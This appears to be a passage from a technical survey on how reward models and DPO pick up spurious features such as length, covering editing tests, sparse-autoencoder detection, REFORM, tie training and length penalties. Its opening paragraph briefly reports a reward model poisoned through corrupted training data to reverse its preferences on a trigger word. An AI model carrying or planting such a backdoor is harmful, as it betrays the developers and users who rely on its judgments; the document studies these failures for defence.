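Researchers can also test reward models by editing responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes tests on four reward models, using only pairs that the model being tested had ordered correctly. In one test, GPT-4o replaced the words that most influenced the score, without changing the meaning, until the order flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning that the better response might be harmful and a note that the worse one was helpful and safe. One reward model had also learned from deliberately corrupted training data to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained a certain word.

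The researchers then looked for signs of these flips inside the reward models. They trained a small classifier on the difference between the two responses' activations to tell edited pairs from original ones. For HH-RLHF pairs and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier correctly labeled 50.9% of paraphrased and original pairs from the raw activations, which is close to guessing, and 94.6% from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The edits therefore activated a recognizable set of features, which the researchers call unstable.

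A correction trained on these features restored the right order in 81.3% of the pairs with added notes but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. The notes are all similar, while a paraphrase can change a response in many ways.

These tests show that a reward model can fail but don't measure how often it does, because the paraphrasing continued until the order flipped. They also assume that the edits wouldn't change people's preferences, which is doubtful for the added notes, since a person might take a warning about a response seriously.

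Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder without editing anything. They added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses ($h^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h^-$) in two safety datasets, and scored the feature by

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The highest-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, which means that it was at least 3.9 times as active on one side as on the other. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them. They used these to rank the preference pairs, and report that discarding the lowest-ranked pairs made new reward models safer.

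The discarded features may be more interesting than the 32 that were kept to someone looking for spurious features. They strongly separate chosen from rejected responses but have little to do with safety, which the labels were supposed to record.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, let the reward model guide the search for its own errors. Their method, REFORM, needs a language model that reliably writes bad responses, which they get by training on preference pairs with the labels reversed. This model, $\pi^-$, proposes likely next tokens, and the method picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

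$$r(x, [y, t]) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y)$$

where $y$ is the response so far. The first term favors tokens that the reward model scores highly, and the second keeps the text fluent. The result should be a bad response with a high score. To find good responses with low scores, the method starts from a well-trained model and searches in the other direction.

The researchers searched for errors on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, added the failures to the data with the correct labels, and retrained the reward model. For HH-RLHF, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. They then edited test responses by making them wordier or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. The new reward models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On unedited HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7%,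 a difference well within chance for 512 test pairs.

Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether the generated responses were good or bad as intended. The training used the method's own labels without a human check. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that annotators could label the examples instead. They also note that the method finds failures but not the reasons for them. Someone still has to read the examples and work out what they have in common.

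### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A list of features and a measure of quality | Features not on the list, and quality differences that nobody measured |
| Editing | A feature to edit, and annotators or a reward model | Features that nobody can change separately |
| WIMHF | Preference pairs and an embedding model | Correctness, and features whose value depends on the prompt |
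| Data attribution | The model before and after training, and examples of the behavior or prompts that reveal it | Behavior that the prompts do not trigger |
| Sparse autoencoder on a reward model | The reward model's activations, and edited or labeled pairs | Edits unlike those used to train the detector |
| REFORM | A reward model, and language models that write reliably good and bad responses | The reasons for the failures |

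WIMHF needs no list of features, but the features it finds can still be too coarse. In Community Alignment, it found 24 distinct features with 32 in total and 72 distinct features with 128 in total, though more of them overlapped in the larger set. WIMHF also uses only the responses. Including the prompt hardly improved predictions on average, but it raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF.

Methods that compare the responses in existing pairs also can't detect a preference for a feature if the responses never differ in it. If every response in a dataset sounds confident, neither a regression nor a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences will show how annotators react to doubt. A developer can find out by rewriting some of the responses to express doubt and having annotators compare them with the originals.

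## Why spurious correlations are learned and how to reduce them

A model can learn to prefer long answers from a dataset that favors them, even when that bias is known. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out when DPO gives weight to a spurious feature and why more data of the same kind may not remove that weight. As a remedy, they propose adding pairs of equally good responses to the training data.

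### What determines the weight on a spurious feature

They study a log-linear policy, a simplified language model that scores each response by multiplying fixed features by weights and adding the results. DPO can change only the weights. Let $d$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights from the starting model. The DPO loss for a pair is then

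$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d)$$

When margins are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the gradient averaged over all pairs is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,M\theta, \qquad \mu = E[d], \quad M = E[dd^\top]$$

Here $\mu$ is the chosen response's average lead on each feature. The second-moment matrix $M$ contains the average product of every two feature differences, including each difference multiplied by itself. Setting the gradient to zero gives the weights that training approaches:

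$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,M^{-1}\mu$$

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. It may predict the winner on average, as length does if chosen responses tend to be longer. It may also vary with a core feature, in which case the equation divides the credit for the preference between the two. With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, second moments of 1 and a cross moment of $\rho$, the spurious weight is

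$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

The numbers in this table are an illustration, not experimental results. They use $\beta = 1$ and an average core lead of 0.4.

| Average spurious lead | Cross moment | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the first row, the spurious feature gains weight only because it predicts the winner. In the second row, it varies with the core feature but does not predict the winner on average, and the model learns to penalize it. Moya and colleagues call this effect correlation leakage. The third row combines both effects. The correlation with the core feature explains part of the spurious feature's lead, so its weight is lower than in the first row.

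The last row is an exception. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, so their result does not cover cases where the two channels cancel exactly. They cancel when preferred responses lead on the spurious feature only as much as its correlation with the core feature predicts. This happens if annotators judge only correctness, the model measures correctness perfectly, and length varies linearly with correctness, because length then adds no information about the label beyond what correctness provides.

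Real projects rarely meet those conditions. Annotators may like length for its own sake, or the model may measure correctness imperfectly, so that length helps predict which response is correct. The regression in the previous section had the same problem when its fact-checker made mistakes.

Stopping early can also leave weight on a spurious feature. $\theta$ is zero at the start of training, so the first update is proportional to $\mu$ alone. In the last row of the table, that update gives the spurious feature half as much weight as the core feature, although further training would remove the spurious feature's weight.

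### Why more data may not help

$\mu$ and $M$ describe the distribution from which the pairs come, so a larger sample gives more precise estimates of them but does not change them. As the sample grows, the weights therefore settle closer to the values in the table. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance after deployment into two parts. One comes from estimation error and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The other comes from the difference between training and deployment, and it remains however many pairs the developer collects.

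A spurious weight does harm only if that difference exists. As long as longer answers are also the correct ones, rewarding length helps the model pick the right answer. In the seasons example, suppose A leads C by 1 in correctness and C leads A by 3 in length. With weights of 0.67 on correctness and 0.27 on length, the wrong answer C scores 0.13 higher.

To test this outside the log-linear setting, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated preferences. They gave each item a hidden quality, generated noisy core features and spurious features from it, and mixed all the features through a second network with fixed random weights, so the trained network received only the mixed features. In the adversarial test, they reversed the relation between the spurious features and quality.

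Accuracy on this test stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features. The design made this hard to avoid because the best evidence of quality during training was a spurious feature with a noise level of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the core features. The result shows that more data cannot correct this kind of dependence, but it does not show how strong the dependence is in human preference data.

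### How tie training works

Tie training adds pairs whose two responses are equally good but differ in spurious features. The developer labels one response in each pair, chosen at random, as preferred and then trains on the pair. Unlike the tie models in the section on strength of preference, this method does not change the loss function.

As the first section explained, a label that contradicts the model has a larger gradient than one that agrees with it. Labels from a coin toss therefore narrow the margin on average. At a margin of $m$, the average loss is

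$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Since the responses do not differ in core features, training can reduce the margin only by changing the spurious weights. The pull disappears once those weights no longer favor either response. By contrast, a developer who adds many pairs in which the shorter response wins can push the weight on length below zero and teach the model to dislike long answers.

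The labels on ties must be balanced. If the developer always marked the shorter response as preferred, the ties would add a bias toward short responses.

Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training data and $T$ the second moment of their spurious differences. In the example with two features, the equations above multiply the spurious weight by

$$\frac{(1-t)(1-\rho^2)}{(1-t)(1-\rho^2) + t\,T}$$

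The next table continues the illustration from its third row, where the weights were 0.67 and 0.27.

| Share of ties | Core weight, $T=1$ | Spurious weight, $T=1$ | Core weight, $T=5$ | Spurious weight, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Adding as many ties as ordinary pairs lowers the spurious weight from 0.27 to 0.11 when $T=1$. The core weight rises to 0.74, because the core feature now explains more of the preferences. With these weights, the correct answer A scores 0.40 higher than C, instead of 0.13 lower. Ties with a larger spurious difference lower the spurious weight more, so 10% of ties with $T=5$ reduce it more than 30% with $T=1$.

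The developer still needs ordinary pairs, because ties alone contain no evidence that correctness is good.

### What the theory assumes about ties

The formulas assume that margins stay small. When margins grow, the weights can end up larger than predicted. Moya and colleagues corrected for this in their linear simulations by using the average slope of the sigmoid at the trained margins, and the predictions then matched the measured weights again.

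For several spurious features, the proof also requires that adding ties does not strengthen the combined effect of the two channels. Ties reduce reliance only on features that differ between the tied responses, so ties that vary length but not formatting will not directly reduce a preference for headings.

The two responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality. In one linear simulation, core differences in the added pairs had a variance of 0.1 and spurious differences had a variance of 5, yet the weights changed almost as the theory for exact ties predicts. But as core differences grow, the model begins to learn from the random labels that those differences don't matter.

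Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain ties:

- If the developer knows the spurious feature, they can edit it directly, for example by changing the length of a response while keeping its content.
- If the developer has only a list of suspects, they can make several rewrites that change style, length or formatting.
- Without a list, they can pair responses taken from other prompts. Two recipes are equally useless as answers to the question about the seasons, and they probably differ in many incidental ways.

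The last approach can reduce dependence on features that nobody has identified, but it has the weakest connection to the mistakes a developer cares about, because a model may treat length differently in relevant answers than in irrelevant ones. Building good ties automatically and at scale is still an open problem.

### Tests of tie training

In the neural network test, Moya and colleagues made ties by reversing an item's spurious features and keeping its core features. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. Accuracy was still about 45 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted with it, down from about 70 points without ties, so the network continued to rely heavily on spurious features. Ties helped little when the training set was small,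 because estimation error then caused most of the mistakes.

A second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters. Each prompt described a traveler's needs and two hotels, and the model had to recommend one. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, the better hotel also had better values on seven irrelevant attributes, including building age, lobby size and street number. A formula supplied all the labels, so the test didn't involve human annotators or an AI judge.

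The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs for one pass. In other runs, they added about 2,100 ties, which made up 30% of the data. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value. In an "informative" tie, one hotel had the best irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst, assigned at random. In an uninformative tie, these attributes followed the hotels' true values as usual, so they were similar for both hotels.

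| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties only | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 22.5 percentage points without lowering it on the original distribution. Uninformative ties, which control for the number of added training pairs, account for 12.7 points of that gain. The informative ties' larger differences in irrelevant attributes account for the other 9.8. When the correlation was absent, all the mixtures did about equally well.

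Even a small number of ties improved accuracy a lot. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10% of the data, or about 560 pairs, raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.1% to about 75.5%. When ties made up half the data, accuracy rose to 86.4%.

These results are strong evidence for the mechanism, but the setting suits the method unusually well. The researchers knew the true value of every hotel, could change the irrelevant attributes alone, and used a correlation strength of 0.99. Human preference data has none of these advantages. The model is also small, and nobody has yet shown that tie training reduces length bias or sycophancy in a large language model trained on human labels.

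### Choosing which ties to train on

Training on a tie barely changes a model that already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training on only the most useful ties. The method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs and uses it to score each tie. It then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

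They measure spurious reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin, before multiplying by $\beta$. If $d_s$ is the difference between two responses' spurious features, this measure is

$$E(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_s\cdot d_s)^2\big]$$

The influence of a tie is the amount by which adding it with a small weight would lower $E$. For tie $j$, with margin $m_j$ and spurious difference $d_j$, it is

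$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\,\nabla_s E\cdot K_s^{-1}d_j$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs. The hyperbolic tangent is the strength of the tie's push on the weights, which is zero when the margin is zero. The last part measures whether the push is in a direction that lowers $E$. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs hold the spurious weights in place, after the core weights have adjusted.

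Some ties have negative influence and increase reliance on spurious features. For example, a tie may reduce the weight on length but raise the weight on formatting because the two are correlated in the ordinary pairs. When tie weights are small, influences add up, so the best choice for a fixed number of ties is the ones with the highest influence. When many ties enter training at full weight, they also affect each other, and two ties whose responses differ in the same way may be little better than one.

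Influence is expensive to calculate for a language model. It requires a gradient for every tie, an estimate of the loss's curvature and a separate set of ties for measuring reliance. Margin selection is a cheaper alternative that picks the ties with the largest absolute margins, which a developer can find by running the trained model and the starting model on each response. Under the assumption that spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to

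$$m_j\tanh\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5.

Moya and colleagues tested the selection rules under reversed correlations. The table compares margin selection with ties picked at random from the same pool.

| Test | Selected ties | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | About 300 |
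| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |

Selection reduced the number of ties needed in these comparisons by one-third to two-thirds. Margin selection did about as well as influence selection on the first three tests and better on the emoji test, so calculating influence brought no clear benefit. In the log-linear model, where the researchers could calculate influence exactly, influence predicted the effect of individual ties with an error of 4.2%.

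The emoji test is the closest to ordinary preference data. It used 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which only one response was safe, and that response was always preferred. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each response, usually putting more in the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. With 500 ties, accuracy after reversing the pattern was 68.4% with margin selection and 59.3% with random selection. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

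High accuracy under a reversed correlation can be misleading, because a model that has learned to dislike diamonds would also do well. The researchers therefore tested the log-linear model and the neural network with the correlation removed. The log-linear model scored 80.2% with 100 selected ties, compared with 77.1% with random ties and 71.0% without ties. Selecting ties had thus reduced its reliance on the spurious features, not just reversed it.

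Training on the full pool reduced that reliance but slightly lowered accuracy on the original distribution, where the spurious features still predicted the winner. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% for the log-linear model and from 83.7% to 82.8% for the neural network.

Selection reduces the number of training pairs needed, but a developer still has to build and score the whole pool and train an extra model before selecting. Selection would reduce annotators' work only if people check the selected ties instead of the full pool.

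### Other remedies

Other methods change different parts of training, and each requires the developer to know something else in advance.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pairs | The data | Responses that are equally good or equally irrelevant |
| Counterfactual pairs | The data | An edit that changes only the intended feature |
| Length term | The loss | A suitable size for the penalty |
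| Latent-variable debiasing | The reward model's input | A measure of the spurious feature, or labels from several identified annotators |

RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds neutral pairs with soft labels when training a reward model. According to Moya and colleagues, its method of adding pairs does not target particular features. A neutral pair with a soft label of 0.5 has the same average loss as in tie training, so the two methods should reduce spurious weights similarly. The practical difference is that tie training works with code that accepts only a winner and a loser.

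A counterfactual pair consists of a response and an edited version with one feature changed. If the edit changes length but not content, the pair can serve as a tie. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used counterfactual pairs to reduce length bias. An edit can also change the content and keep the length, for example by replacing the correct explanation in A with the wrong one from C. The correct version then wins, and length cannot explain the label. Such pairs give the model direct evidence about correctness, which ties do not, but someone has to know which version is correct.

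*Selective Tie Learning* notes that RRM and the counterfactual method against length bias both keep many of the added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute. Both methods are similar enough to tie training that selecting pairs by margin might reduce this extra compute, but the paper does not test this.

### Length terms in the loss

A length term corrects for one known feature without adding any pairs. Suppose a developer wants to maximize the reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each token in the response. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty gives the loss

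$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda(L_{\text{chosen}} - L_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $L$ is the length in tokens. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer, the term adds 1 to the margin. At $m=0$, the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the gradient rises to 0.73, because the response won despite its length.

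Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), among others, added a length correction to the preference loss. SimPO normalizes by length instead. Other researchers have built reward models that separate a quality score from a length signal.

These methods don't require judging which responses are equally good, and they add almost no computation. But they correct only for length, and a single $\lambda$ applies the same penalty to every prompt, even those that call for a long answer. If annotators chose a longer response because it contained a necessary step, the length term will discount that preference too.

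### Removing the feature from the reward model's input

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to remove spurious information before the reward model scores a response. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response. They first use variational inference, a method for approximating hidden variables, to estimate the variables unrelated to the spurious feature. They then train the reward model on those variables alone.

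The first version of their theory requires a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, such as response length. They prove that one can recover the information in all the hidden variables that are independent of this measure. The main condition is that the spurious variables respond to changes in the measure strongly enough to be detected. Two values of the measure can be enough, whereas an earlier result needed more than twice as many values as there were spurious variables.

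The weakness of this approach is its definition of a spurious variable. If correct answers in the data tend to be longer, correctness is not independent of length, so the paper's definition counts correctness as spurious and the reward model would lose information about it. The guarantee therefore fits data in which the spurious feature varies independently of quality, but fits poorly when a strong model writes long, correct answers and a weak one writes short, wrong ones. Tie training avoids this problem because it keeps the correlated pairs and adds others in which only the spurious feature changes.

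A second version does not need a measure of the spurious feature. It allows each annotator's reward to depend on a different set of hidden variables and keeps the variables that all annotators share. To recover the core variables, Ng and colleagues assume that every annotator uses all of them and that no spurious variable influences everyone. They also assume that each reward is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, with weights that vary enough between annotators.

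If every annotator likes long answers, length counts as a core variable. If only low-income students care whether an answer mentions the Pell Grant, that preference counts as spurious, even though it may matter most to them. The method would then treat a real disagreement as a bias and remove it.

Ng and colleagues report that their method reduced spurious correlations and produced more robust reward models in experiments with synthetic and text data. These experiments used the first version, with a known measure, so they do not test whether disagreement between annotators can identify spurious features in practice.

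### Checking the remedies

All the methods based on ties depend on someone's judgment that two responses are equally good, and annotators who share a bias will misjudge this. For example, if they think 200 extra words make up for a small factual error, they will rate a long answer with an error equal to a short answer without one. Balanced labels on such pairs teach the model that length makes up for errors, so the ties preserve the bias they were meant to remove. Fact-checking each response separately would reveal the problem.

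Creating tied pairs by editing responses avoids this comparison, but an edit can change more than the intended feature, as happened in the editing tests in the previous section. If the edit also changes the quality of the response, the model learns from the random labels to ignore that difference in quality.

Margin selection can make this worse, because a good model gives a large margin to a pair in which one response is better. Suppose that 10% of the edits in a pool damaged the content. The margins of the sound ties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and damage adds 2 to the margin in favor of the original. If the developer selects the fifth of the pool with the largest absolute margins, about 35% of the selected ties will be damaged. Annotators should therefore check the selected ties rather than a random sample from the pool, which would have a much lower error rate.

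The main risk of length terms and methods that remove a feature from the input is losing a preference that people really have. A developer can test for this with prompts on which the longer answer is better for a clear reason, such as a request for every step of a proof. A model that has stopped relying on length should still choose the complete proof, but should choose the short answer when the additional text only repeats it. If it prefers the short answer in both cases, the correction has replaced a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones.
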